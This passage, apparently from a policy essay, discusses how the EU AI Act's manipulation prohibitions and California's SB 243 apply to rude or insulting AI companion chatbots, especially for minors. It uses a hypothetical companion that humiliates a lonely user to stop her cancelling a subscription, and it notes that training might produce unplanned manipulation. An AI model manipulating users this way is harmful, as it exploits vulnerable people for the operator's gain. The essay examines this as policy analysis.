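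An openly requested roast is unlikely to meet that test, but a companion that humiliates a lonely user whenever she tries to cancel her subscription comes much closer. The prohibitions cover a system's effect as well as its objective, which could matter if training produces manipulation that nobody planned. But they require significant harm, which would be difficult to prove for an app that slowly makes someone feel worse. Long-term depression might count as a disability, but a week of low mood probably wouldn't.

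Both laws give children more protection, though neither forbids a chatbot from being rude to them. Article 5 lists age as a vulnerability. Under SB 243, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

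The design should be stricter than this. Teenagers could still get honest criticism of their homework, but they shouldn't be able to unlock personal insults or a cruel romantic partner. Some would lose a game they enjoy, such as out-bullying Alice. Enforcing the limit would mean checking documents or guessing ages from conversations, so adults would give up some privacy to protect children.
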